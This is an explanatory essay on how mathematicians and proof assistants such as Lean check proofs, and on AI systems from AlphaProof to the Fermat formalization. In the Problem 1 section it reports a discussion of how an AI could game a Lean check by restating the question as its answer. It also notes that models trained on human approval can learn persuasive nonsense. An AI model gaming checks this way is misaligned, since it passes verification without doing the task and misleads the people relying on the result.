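# How superhuman AI in mathematics changes proof checking and the work of research mathematicians

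## How mathematicians come to accept a proof

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a theorem from axioms or earlier theorems. Mathematicians write proofs in prose and formulas, other mathematicians read them, and a result counts as established once specialists in the area believe the argument. Computers have done part of this work since the 1970s, and AI now does a good deal of it too. In 2024 AI systems were solving school olympiad problems. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Some of the new proofs are code that a computer has fully checked but no person has read, so it matters what human readers were contributing.

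### Reading and refereeing

In principle, checking a proof is mechanical. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, quotes the number theorist Mel Nathanson's description of the ideal, in which each line is "a simple consequence of the previous lines" or of an earlier theorem. The chain ends at the axioms, nowadays almost always those of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, usually with the axiom of choice. (Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. As Granville tells it, most mathematicians dealt with the news by carrying on as before.)

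Mathematicians leave out of a journal proof whatever they expect a specialist to fill in, because a proof with every step written down would be too long for anyone to take in. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) provides the best evidence on how journals check these proofs. Greiffenhagen, a sociologist, held 95 interviews, nearly all with journal editors, and collected 100 technical reports by referees, the mathematicians a journal asks to check a paper.

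At the most prestigious journals, editors first ask a few senior people for a quick opinion on whether the result is important. If the answers are favourable, they send the paper to someone else, often younger, to check that it is correct. Usually only one person does this, because refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average and editors are reluctant to ask two people to do the same work. Some of the interviewees had spent 50 hours on one paper. Referees look for the place where the difficulty must lie, and few check every line. One interviewee, who had worked on the problem and knew where the hard step had to come, would open a 70-page paper at page 37. Another had read the first part of a 34-page paper closely, found it excellent, and "simply believed the second part because it was very plausible."

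The author's reputation also affects how closely a proof is checked. Referees normally know who wrote the paper, and they read a newcomer more suspiciously than someone whose earlier work has held up. One editor told Greiffenhagen that the process would break down if every paper had to meet the standard applied to a new PhD's work. The practice is defensible because referees' time is scarce and the author remains responsible for any error.

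Referees seldom catch an error that kills a theorem. Far more often they meet a gap, a step they cannot follow, and ask about it. Most gaps close with a few more lines of explanation. Some don't. When Andrew Wiles submitted his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the referee Nick Katz sent him frequent questions by email, and Wiles answered them easily until one turned out to expose a fundamental flaw. Katz had earlier sat through Wiles's own lecture course on the proof and missed it. (Wiles later repaired the argument.)

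After publication, other mathematicians check a result less formally by trying to use it. If it is wrong, it eventually conflicts with other work. Greiffenhagen's interviewees put more weight on this than on refereeing, which one of them said "adds a bit of certainty." But mistakes in a paper nobody uses can go unnoticed indefinitely, and mathematicians who cite a paper have often relied on its results without checking them. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) call such reliance knowledge by testimony, or knowledge from being told, and ask how mathematics can claim a special certainty if its proofs depend on it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on, so people rely on authors they know and journals they trust.

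This works fairly well for a proof that an expert can skim to find the hard steps, but badly for one that is laborious throughout or whose decisive step is the output of a program.

### Three proofs that reading could not settle

In 1852 Francis Guthrie, colouring a map of the counties of England, noticed that four colours were enough to give neighbouring counties different colours, and asked whether this holds for every map. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that it does. They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of small arrangements of regions, called configurations, and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. They also showed that it cannot contain any of them, because replacing the configuration with something smaller would produce a smaller map that still needs five colours. This contradiction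 means that no map needs five colours. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) gives the length of the list as 1,476.

In the earlier proof of the four-colour theorem, a computer did the second half of the argument, and people had to check the first half by hand. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1997), in *The Four-Colour Theorem*, found the first half more disturbing because it was so complicated and tedious that, as far as they knew, nobody had ever checked it completely. They tried to read the proof themselves, soon gave up, and spent a year constructing their own. Their proof needed only 633 configurations, and they wrote the hand-checkable part so that a computer could also check it in minutes.

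Gonthier (2008) pointed out in *Formal Proof* that a reader could reasonably inspect the text of either proof but not the code, and that running the code again adds little because a programmer's mistake gives the same wrong answer every time. In 2000 Gonthier's group proved that part of the 1997 code was correct, but this raised the question of whether they had correctly described what the code was supposed to do. They concluded that they needed to put the whole theorem into a form that a machine could check, which they finished doing in 2005.

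The proof of the Kepler conjecture gave referees even more trouble. In 1611, Johannes Kepler conjectured that the densest way to pack equal balls in space is the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 percent of the volume. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that combined a long text with large computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious journals, gave it to twelve referees. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that the review dragged on for years "until the referees became exhausted and quit." They had found the many specific assertions they checked to be essentially correct and were strongly convinced that the approach was sound, but they could not certify the whole proof. The full proof came out in 2006 without that certification, and the editors adopted a policy that referees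 of computer-assisted proofs need not check the computer part line by line and should instead examine how the authors guarded against error.

By then, Hales had started a project to bypass referees by producing a formal proof, in which a computer checks every step down to the basic rules of logic. The project ended in 2014, after about 20 work-years, and produced about half a million lines of code. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours, but checking the proof of nearly a thousand inequalities takes about 5,000 hours of processor time.

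In Peter Scholze's case, the doubts were his own. Scholze, of the University of Bonn, was working with Dustin Clausen on a replacement for topological spaces, the standard setting for studying continuity. The replacement would work for analysis over the real numbers only if one theorem held. According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math*, Scholze worked out the proof in his head during one week of July 2019 and wrote it down in November.

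Scholze's reputation would usually have been enough for other mathematicians to accept his proof. In December 2020 he asked for a machine check instead, writing in *Liquid tensor experiment* (Scholze, 2020) that for a theorem this basic, "being 99.9% sure is not enough." He thought that nobody else had dared to look at the details, and as far as he knew, every study group on the subject had stopped short of this proof. Others would use the theorem without examining its proof, so a mistake might never be found. He had also once produced a proof of a different conjecture that satisfied some top mathematicians but turned out to contain a fatal error.

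About a dozen mathematicians, coordinated by Johan Commelin, worked on formalizing Scholze's proof. Commelin had worried that after two years' work people would dismiss the result as something they already knew, since Scholze had proved it. On 29 May 2021 the group finished verifying the part of the proof that Scholze trusted least. The main theorem still lacked a complete formal proof, although press reports treated the work as finished. The volunteers completed that proof on 14 July 2022, according to the Lean community's *Introducing Mathlib Changelog*.

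### How a proof assistant works

All three of these checks used a proof assistant, which is software that checks every logical step of definitions, statements and proofs that people write as code. Gonthier used Coq, and Hales's team used mainly HOL Light. Scholze's volunteers used Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013. Lean is now the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Formalization means writing a statement or a proof in the language of a proof assistant.

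Here is a complete piece of Lean:

```
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n

theorem double_two : double 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The first line is a definition. It introduces an operation called `double`, which takes a natural number `n` and returns `n + n`. The second line begins with a name for the theorem. Between the colon and the sign `:=` stands the formal statement, the code for what is to be proved, here that doubling 2 gives 4. Whatever follows `:=` is the proof. The word `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself, and it works when both sides compute to the same thing. Lean replaces `double 2` with `2 + 2`, computes 4, and finds 4 on the other side as well. (This device goes a long way. Gonthier's proof used it to dispose of a check with 20 million cases in what looks like a single step.)

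Research proofs are longer, and people rarely spell out every inference. They write commands such as "argue by induction on `n`", which Lean expands into a full proof. The kernel, the small part of the program that accepts or rejects proofs, then checks the result. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as having the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. In this logic, every statement is a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the object's type and compares it with the statement, much as a compiler compares types to catch code that adds a number to a word.

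This design lets the rest of the software be faulty without doing harm, because the kernel rejects any bad argument that a command expands into. HOL Light's kernel is only a few hundred lines long. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) describes a formal proof in that system as more reliable "by orders of magnitude" than one that has passed ordinary peer review. A kernel could still have a soundness bug, a fault that lets a false proof through, which is one reason to run important proofs through independent checkers as well.

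Large projects need a way to leave holes, and Lean provides one in the word `sorry`. Suppose somebody changes the second line of the example to this:

```
theorem double_two : double 2 = 5 := sorry
```

Lean compiles a file that contains `sorry`, but it warns that the declaration uses it. The Lean community's *Mathlib Manual* describes `sorry` as a temporary placeholder, which lets people outline a proof before they can complete each part. Scholze's volunteers worked this way. In an update written after the 2021 milestone, the Lean community said the remaining task was to remove the `sorry` from the statement of the main theorem. `sorry` uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, including that 2 × 2 = 5. To check for it, one types `#print axioms` and the theorem's name, and Lean lists every axiom that the theorem relies on, directly or through other results. The Lean language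 reference names three standard axioms that are harmless. If `sorryAx` is in the list, one knows, without reading the proof, that the theorem or a result it relies on has a gap.

No such command exists for a wrong definition. Suppose someone had mistakenly typed `n + 2` instead of `n + n` in the first line. Then `double 2` is still 4, the original theorem still compiles without a warning, and the kernel correctly accepts it. But the theorem is no longer about doubling. The kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, not against what the author meant. Lean users can run a comparator, which checks that the theorem proved in the code is exactly a given trusted statement, but according to the Lean reference, the trusted statement must itself be correct. Somebody therefore has to read the statement, the definitions it uses, and the definitions those use.

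The Kepler team designed their statement with such a reader in mind. Take balls of radius 1, and let V be the set of their centres, so that any two points of V are at least 2 apart. The theorem is that for every such V there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number of points of V within distance r of the origin is at most

πr³/√18 + cr².

A ball of radius 1 has volume 4π/3 and the container has volume 4πr³/3, so the fraction of space filled is the number of points divided by r³, up to effects at the boundary. The theorem bounds this fraction by π/√18 + c/r. As r grows, c/r approaches zero and the bound approaches π/√18, about 0.74. The formal statement mentions neither volume nor density. Hales writes that the team took care to keep measure theory out of it, which means readers don't have to trust a formal definition of volume.

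Few modern theorems allow this, because most are stated using many layers of definitions. In Lean, most of those definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems on which other proofs build. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Mathlib had nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code, from over 700 contributors. People review what goes into the library. This review matters less for proofs, since the kernel checks them anyway, but it is the main safeguard for definitions. The kernel would accept a subtly wrong definition, which would then change the meaning of every theorem stated with it.

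Mathlib is still far from covering current research. *The Annals Challenge*, a post on the Xena blog, describes a team that set out to write formal statements, without proofs, for theorems published in the *Annals* since 2020. They had managed about 20 percent of the papers, and had to build many new definitions and get them into Mathlib. Meanwhile, AI has made it faster to write the formal proofs. Hales reports that in September 2026 an AI system formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean, whereas formalizing the Kepler proof had taken people 20 work-years. If formal proofs can be written that quickly, reading statements and definitions becomes the slow part.

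### True, proved, understood

People who ask whether a result holds up may want to know whether the theorem is true, whether the text proves it, or whether anyone understands why it is true. In ordinary refereeing, one reader considers all three questions at once, so they are easy to confuse. The older cases show that the answer to one can be yes while the answer to another is no.

Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879. The theorem is true, but his proof was wrong, and nobody noticed for ten years. Kempe tried to free a colour by swapping two colours along a chain of regions, and he overlooked that one swap can disrupt the chain needed for the next. His method was still good, and the later proofs refine it.

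The Kepler conjecture has a formal proof, but Hales and his colleagues do not claim to have verified the proof that Hales and Ferguson submitted in 1998, or its computer code. Hales divides people who formalize proofs into scribes, who copy the original faithfully, and revisionists, who overhaul it, and he counts himself among the revisionists. His team used a different way of cutting up space, from a 2007 paper by Christian Marchal, and rewrote the argument as they went, correcting hundreds of small errors. A formal proof also does not show that an accompanying prose text is correct unless somebody has compared the two. When an AI produces both, that comparison still has to be done separately.

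Understanding is harder to define, and mathematicians disagree about how important it is to the purpose of a proof (William Thurston put it first). But they can tell when it is missing. Robin Thomas and three others had re-proved the four-colour theorem to their own satisfaction, yet Thomas (1998), in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, still described it as "not yet fully understood." Formalization sometimes helps people understand a proof. Gonthier's group had to make every step explicit, and in doing so they found what they believed was a new way to define when a map can lie flat in the plane. Gonthier thought that perhaps the most promising thing about formal proof was that it "compels us to understand why a proof works." But his group wrote their proof themselves, and it is not obvious that anyone would learn as much from code that an AI had written for them.

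## Olympiad problems, from AlphaProof in 2024 to perfect scores in 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students that began in 1959. Each country sends a team of up to six, who work individually. They have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two days. Each answer must be a written proof and earns up to seven points, so a perfect score is 42. The organisers appoint mathematicians, called coordinators, who mark the proofs and agree each score with the leader of the contestant's team. The problems need no calculus or other university mathematics, but almost no one solves the hardest ones. In 2024, five of the 609 contestants solved Problem 6.

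The contest suits AI developers because its problems are new each year and they can compare their systems' scores with those of human contestants. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) announced that two of the company's systems had together solved four of that year's six problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, solved the other three.

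### Training against Lean

A model can learn proofs from prose or from formal code. Prose mathematics is plentiful, but no program can reliably check it, and models trained on it produce steps that look right but are wrong. Lean checks every step of a formal proof, but people have written comparatively little Lean code. AlphaProof's developers made up for the shortage by having AI write the practice problems. They published the method in *Nature* in November 2025 as *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Nature Asia, 2025).

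AlphaProof's developers started with about a million problems in ordinary language and trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate them into formal statements. Formalization by AI is called autoformalization. *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey, puts the output at 80 million statements, because the translator wrote many different versions of each problem. Some versions changed the problem's meaning. Lemmata's *alphaproof and the imo*, a blogger's close reading of the 2024 solutions, explains that this did no harm because the developers just needed a lot of problems in Lean. A mistranslated problem was still a precise statement that AlphaProof could practise on by trying to prove or disprove it.

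The part that learns is a neural network with 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. It takes the state of an unfinished proof, meaning the facts available so far and whatever still has to be shown, and outputs possible next commands and an estimate of how promising the state is. According to the survey, the developers trained it first on 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) and then on 300,000 pairs of a proof state and a command.

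AlphaProof runs the suggested commands in Lean. Lean either rejects a command or returns a new state, from which the network suggests further commands. There are far too many possible sequences to try them all, so the program uses the estimates to decide which branches to extend. Google DeepMind took this scheme from AlphaZero, its program for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaProof treats a line of Lean as a move and a finished proof that Lean accepts as a win.

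The network trains on each proof the search finds, which makes it more likely to choose the commands that led to that proof. It can then prove harder statements, and those proofs become new training material. This process, called reinforcement learning, ran for weeks before the contest. Nobody had to mark the proofs because Lean's kernel checked them. A network trained on human approval can learn to write persuasive nonsense, but the kernel accepts a proof only if its logic is valid.

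The reward took no account of whether a proof was readable. The proofs were hard to follow, so human Lean experts added the explanatory comments in the published code. When Wieser (2024) announced the proofs on the Lean users' chat site, in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, Floris van Doorn called them "so incredibly ugly, it's amazing." The proof of Problem 2 opens with an induction on the number 12, written as (10)+2. The whole argument is in the base case, and the induction step is trivial. The argument is valid, and van Doorn thought a human contestant would probably get full marks for it.

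For the hardest problems, the developers continued training AlphaProof during the contest. It generated variants of the problem it was stuck on and tried to prove those too. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), training at this stage drops the 80 million general problems and uses only the target problem and its variants. The lectures compare this to a mathematician trying special cases and looking for useful lemmas. The network becomes a specialist in one problem, and the developers can restart the process for the next.

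### Four problems out of six

| Problem | Subject | Contestants with full marks | AI result, 2024 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | most | AlphaProof | 7 |
| 2 | Number theory | about a third | AlphaProof | 7 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | 8 | unsolved | 0 |
| 4 | Geometry | most | AlphaGeometry 2 | 7 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | about a third | unsolved | 0 |
| 6 | Algebra | 5 | AlphaProof | 7 |

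Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that chose the problems, marked the solutions by the contest's rules. The score would have earned a student a silver medal, but the systems had far more time. They solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days over others. Scientific American reported more than 60 hours for some problems, compared with nine hours for a student's whole contest, and quoted Gowers as saying that contestants with that much time would "undoubtedly have scored higher." He added that the result was still well beyond earlier automatic provers and that the times would probably come down.

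People had also translated the problems into formal language by hand. The developers had an automatic translator, but its mistakes, which were harmless in practice material, would have led AlphaProof to solve the wrong problem here. Translation was hard even for people. In Problem 5, a snail has to cross a grid with a hidden monster in nearly every row, and the question is how many attempts it needs to be sure of getting through. The problem is easy to understand, but stating it in Lean requires defining an attempt, what the snail knows after each attempt, and a strategy, which turns that knowledge into the next attempt. According to Lemmata, the team needed more than a day to write the statement, and AlphaProof then made no progress on it. On Problem 3, the developers thought for a while that AlphaProof might earn a single point for an intermediate result, but they let it run an extra day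 and got nothing.

Lemmata was also unimpressed by AlphaProof's solution to Problem 6, which concerns functions that satisfy at least one of two equations for every pair of rational numbers. A human solver would typically start by proving general facts about such a function, for instance that it never takes the same value twice, and build on them. AlphaProof instead applied the equations repeatedly and worked through a very long list of cases. Lemmata thought the resulting proof showed that the theorem is true but was useless for understanding why.

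AlphaGeometry 2, which does not use Lean, pairs a deduction engine with a language model (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025, *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*). The engine applies a fixed set of rules to the facts of a diagram until nothing new follows. If it has not reached the desired conclusion, the language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as an extra point, and the engine runs again. Problem 4 asks for a proof that two angles in a figure built on a triangle ABC add up to 180°. AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E, on the line from B through the centre of the inscribed circle, such that the angle AEB is a right angle. This created pairs of similar triangles from which the conclusion followed. AlphaGeometry 2 took 19 seconds once a person had translated the problem. Gowers called the construction "very impressive" and well beyond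 what he had thought possible.

The system could solve 84 percent of the geometry problems set at the IMO from 2000 to 2024. It could not express most of the rest, because its language cannot state inequalities, solid geometry or problems about an arbitrary number of points. Later work casts some doubt on how much of this success came from the suggestions, and the engine's exhaustive deduction seems to account for much of it. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) tested a program that added points at random, which solved 25 of 30 older problems, about as many as the first AlphaGeometry. With better rules for choosing points, the program solved 28, and it needed less than 20 seconds each for the 2024 and 2025 problems. The paper also warns that programming mistakes in AlphaGeometry may have let wrong proofs through, so an IMO gold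 medallist checked the new program's proofs by hand. Lean's kernel guards against such mistakes.

### Why "find all" needs a guess

Problem 1 of 2024 was the easiest of the six, and it shows a difficulty that has nothing to do with finding proofs. Write ⌊x⌋ for the greatest integer that is at most x, so that ⌊2.9⌋ = 2 and ⌊−0.5⌋ = −1. The problem asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum

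⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n.

A proof assistant proves statements, and "find all" is a request. Myers, in *International Mathematical Olympiad 2024, Problem 1*, wrote a Lean version that leaves a blank for the answer. With the names changed, it looks like this:

```
def answer : Set ℝ := sorry

theorem p1 (a : ℝ) :
    a ∈ answer ↔
      ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n → (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ k ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊k * a⌋ := sorry
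```

The theorem is that a number `a` belongs to the set `answer` exactly when n divides the sum for every positive n. The first `sorry` stands for a missing answer and the second, as usual, for a missing proof. Until somebody fills in the answer, there is no definite claim to prove.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python programs, generated hundreds of candidate answers for the problems that needed one, according to a passage from the *Nature* paper quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025). AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove candidates. Suppose the guess for α is "all integers". Then α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2, so the guess is wrong. "Only zero" is also wrong, because α = 2 gives 2 + 4 + … + 2n = n(n + 1), which is always a multiple of n. The right answer is the even integers.

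(Gemini also guessed the answer to the snail problem, which is three attempts however large the grid. Lemmata had suspected that this surprising number was missing from the list, after asking another model for 300 likely answers and not finding it among them. So AlphaProof had the right answer and failed at the proof.)

The proof for Problem 1 is short once one knows the answer. If α is an even integer, the sum is α·n(n + 1)/2, which is n times the integer (α/2)(n + 1). If α is odd, n = 2 gives 3α, which is odd, so the condition fails. Now suppose α is not an integer. Adding 2 to α increases the sum by 2(1 + 2 + … + n) = n(n + 1), a multiple of n. Adding or subtracting 2 therefore doesn't affect the condition, and we can assume α lies between −1 and 1. If α is positive, let m be the first integer for which mα ≥ 1. The first m − 1 terms are 0 and the last is 1, so the sum is 1, which is not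 a multiple of m because m is at least 2. If α is negative, let m be the first integer for which mα < −1. The first m − 1 terms are −1 and the last is −2, so the sum is −(m + 1), which is again not a multiple of m.

This proof follows Evan Chen's *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (2024) except in the last case. There Chen, who coaches olympiad students, chose m as the first integer with mα ≤ −1 and took the last term to be 0. This fails for α = −1/2, where m = 2 and the sum is −1 − 1 = −2, a multiple of 2. Replacing ≤ with < repairs the argument. Most readers would make that change without thinking or never notice the error, but Lean would have rejected the original version.

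But Lean would have accepted a much worse answer, one that only repeats the question. In *The set of all even numbers*, another discussion on the Lean chat site (AaronHu, 2024), Mario Carneiro asked what stops an AI from giving as its answer the set of all α for which every such sum is a multiple of n. With that answer, the two sides of the theorem match, and Lean's `rfl` proves it in one step. Wieser asked what stops a human contestant from doing the same. A human marker would give that answer no points. Myers pointed out that the set of even integers can reasonably be written in several ways, so a program could not mark this problem just by comparing the answer with a model solution. Jason Rute suggested asking a language model to judge whether an answer was specific enough. That would make marking automatic again, but part of the check would then depend on a program that can be wrong.

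### Prose in 2025, full marks in 2026

In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points at the Olympiad, enough for gold. They read the problems in ordinary language and wrote their proofs in prose within the contest's two sessions of four and a half hours each. Nobody had to translate a problem into Lean or fill in an answer first. Both systems missed Problem 6, a combinatorics problem about laying tiles on a grid.

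Without Lean, the proofs could not be checked automatically. The IMO's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its proofs and agree on the scores. The developers also needed another way to reward good proofs in training. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three members of OpenAI's team describe using general reinforcement learning methods on tasks whose results are hard to verify. Their model had at least learned to report when it failed on Problem 6, where it stated that it had no solution.

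In July 2026, AI systems from two Chinese companies achieved the perfect score of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that the first was dots-note-3.0, the lightest of three related models from RedNote, the company behind the social network Xiaohongshu. Zhong (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, credited Huawei with being first. The news agency AFP, in ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026), credited both companies.

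Huawei's system was built for the contest. Zhong describes a program that turns the problem into a formal representation, reasons through it in many steps and uses other software for algebra and drawing figures. He also writes that the IMO had specially invited it. Neither he nor Richard Chen says who marked the solutions, which matters more for prose proofs than it did for AlphaProof's. In 2024 a marker who trusted the translation into Lean and the answer could rely on Lean to check the steps, whereas the score for a prose proof depends on how well the marker reads it.

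### From contests to research

When AlphaProof's results came out in July 2024, someone on the Lean chat site asked whether the system could now be tried on research. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who was leading a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, said no. "IMO is child's play compared to research mathematics," he wrote, because an advance in research can take a person months or years. He later added that contest problems can all be solved with a small, well-defined list of techniques, which a system can learn from past problems. In his own area, he said, the interesting conjectures used definitions that Lean did not yet have, so nobody could pose them to AlphaProof.

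Unlike a researcher, a contestant also knows from the start that a problem has a solution, that the solution is fairly short, and that school mathematics is enough to find it. A researcher may spend years on a statement that is false, or that is true but out of reach of every known method. The contestant also doesn't have to decide whether the problem is worth solving, because someone else already has.

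Others in the discussion expected AI to be useful sooner. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, pictured a mathematician working on a large problem who thinks of a smaller statement that would help but doesn't know whether it is true. An AI that sometimes answered "yes" would save a great deal of time, even if nobody could understand its proof. Gowers had told the *New York Times* that a useful research tool "can't be all that far away." Buzzard thought their fields might explain the disagreement, because Gowers had recently proved a conjecture that was easy to state in Lean.

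Will Sawin proposed testing the question on a list of 573 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Most have elementary statements, and people solve new ones often enough that the test would not be impossibly hard. Myers thought that a list of a thousand unsolved problems would probably contain a few with simple solutions that people had missed. Both were describing problems quite close to an olympiad's, with short statements and perhaps short proofs, and nobody in the discussion was counting on more than that.

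Buzzard noticed a weakness in his own position. He could dismiss an AI's proof of a known theorem by saying it had seen the proof, and its solution to a new contest problem by saying it had seen the techniques. That left only unsolved problems as a test, so he proposed the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a statement of it, and "the competition is to prove it." He added that everyone knew this was ridiculous.

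AI proved the Riemann hypothesis 28 months later. The hypothesis had not been known to be provable, and mathematicians had been trying every technique they had on it since the nineteenth century. The argument from the short list of techniques had implied that progress on contests would stall at the edge of research, and that forecast was wrong. The argument from human working time also failed, because the years people spend on a problem turned out to be a poor predictor of how long AI would take to solve it.

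The contest results do not prove that the optimists were right all along. An olympiad has only six problems, and people read the same solutions in opposite ways. Before the 2025 contest, Lemmata looked at what AlphaProof had solved and wondered whether such systems could produce only straightforward arguments, not ones a person would call creative. That was a fair reading of the proof of Problem 6 but a poor guide to the next two years. Gowers's phrase "useful research tool" also greatly understated what followed.

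Buzzard's point about definitions has held up better. Mathematicians can now state far more in Lean than they could in 2024, but most recent theorems in the *Annals* still lack formal statements. Morrison's worry from the first day of the discussion has also held up. After reading AlphaProof's strange code, Morrison wondered whether future AI and human mathematicians "will find each other mutually comprehensible."

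None of these results tests whether AI can choose a research problem. People gave AI the Riemann hypothesis as a precise question they had already picked out, just as they did with the olympiad problems about the snail and the sums of floors. Buzzard wrote in 2024 that his field has no benchmarks, and that number theorists prove theorems "which help explain how things fit together." He added that a doctoral student has to find an interesting research problem before solving it, and he thought that finding one was already very difficult.

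## Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of code

In 2024, Kevin Buzzard expected little from AlphaProof in number theory, partly because Lean lacked the definitions his field uses. That October he began adding them through a five-year project, funded with £1 million of public money, to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote this in the margin of a book around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Buzzard promised only to reduce the theorem, within the five years, to results already known in the 1980s.

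On 4 September 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its internal models, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, had formalized the entire proof in 11 days. The code is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib. A few days later the blog Computational Complexity (2026) wrote that the news had "hardly caused a stir." Nobody had seriously doubted the theorem, and by then AI was also proving new ones.

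### From the prime number theorem to Fermat

A year earlier, AI had needed a lot of help with a much smaller formalization. The prime number theorem estimates how many primes there are below a given number, and its strong form puts a tighter bound on the error. In January 2024, Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao set the strong form as a challenge for people who formalize mathematics. Lichtman and Han (2025) reported that Gauss, an AI agent built by their startup Math, Inc., had completed it. Math, Inc. puts the result at about 25,000 lines of code. Hales calls it a "quasi-autoformalization" because people had to give the AI more guidance whenever it got stuck.

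Math, Inc. next used Gauss on a project that people were already working on. Maryna Viazovska had solved the eight-dimensional version of the Kepler problem in 2016. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes how she and Sidharth Hariharan set out to formalize her solution in March 2024. Math, Inc. contacted the team in the autumn of 2025. According to the Lean community's account, Gauss had filled 30 of the project's `sorry` placeholders, including an integral that the team had struggled with for months. The company then stopped writing to the team, and Hariharan told Scientific American that they didn't know whether it was still working on the problem. Auguste Poiroux, speaking for the company, said it was too small to improve its system and work on Hariharan's project at the same time, so it concentrated on the system.

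In February 2026 Gauss finished the eight-dimensional proof, which the human team had expected to take another six months. Math, Inc. (2026) then gave it only the paper on the 24-dimensional case. Gauss looked up other literature as needed and completed the formalization in two weeks. The code grew to about 500,000 lines before pruning cut it to about 200,000, which covers both dimensions.

| Theorem | Formal proof completed | Lines of code | Time |
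|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | 2014 | 500,000 | about 20 work-years |
| Strong prime number theorem | September 2025 | 25,000 | a few weeks, with human guidance |
| Sphere packing, dimensions 8 and 24 | early 2026 | 200,000 after pruning | two years for dimension 8, mostly by people; two weeks for dimension 24 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | August 2026 | 13 million | 11 days |

The Kepler team wrote about 25,000 lines per work-year, and the Fermat agents wrote more than a million a day. These rates overstate the difference, because the two projects used different proof assistants and Hales's team was reworking its proof as it went, whereas the agents had a settled text to follow. The Fermat code also includes about 2.5 million lines of automatically generated boilerplate, and about a fifth of the lines in its proof files are word-for-word copies of code elsewhere in the project. Even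 after any reasonable adjustment for these factors, the gap between the Fermat project's 11 days and the Kepler project's 20 work-years remains very large.

### Eleven days in August

Wiles's argument is a proof by contradiction. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p. From this solution one can build the curve

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ),

which is named after Gerhard Frey. Wiles, partly with Richard Taylor, proved that curves of this type are modular. This means that if one counts a curve's solutions modulo each prime, with finitely many exceptions, the counts match the coefficients of a modular form, a function with an unusually large number of symmetries. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then turns this form into a much simpler one, of what is called weight 2 and level 2. No such form exists, so there was no solution to begin with.

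The agents followed a 1995 exposition of this argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor. Buzzard's group is formalizing a more modern proof, which avoids Ribet's theorem and builds toward more general results. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Buzzard notes that Anthropic's version of the argument works only for primes from 17 upwards. The smaller odd primes were already covered, because people had formalized the theorem for the regular primes, which include every odd prime below 37.

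In the first attempts, agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful attempt used the platform Prove2Me, which DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes as a unified tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Each statement sits on a "card". To prove it, an agent may assume the statements on the cards directly below, which other agents can be proving at the same time, so no agent has to keep the whole argument in memory. Each card also has a description in ordinary language so agents can find and reuse what others have proved.

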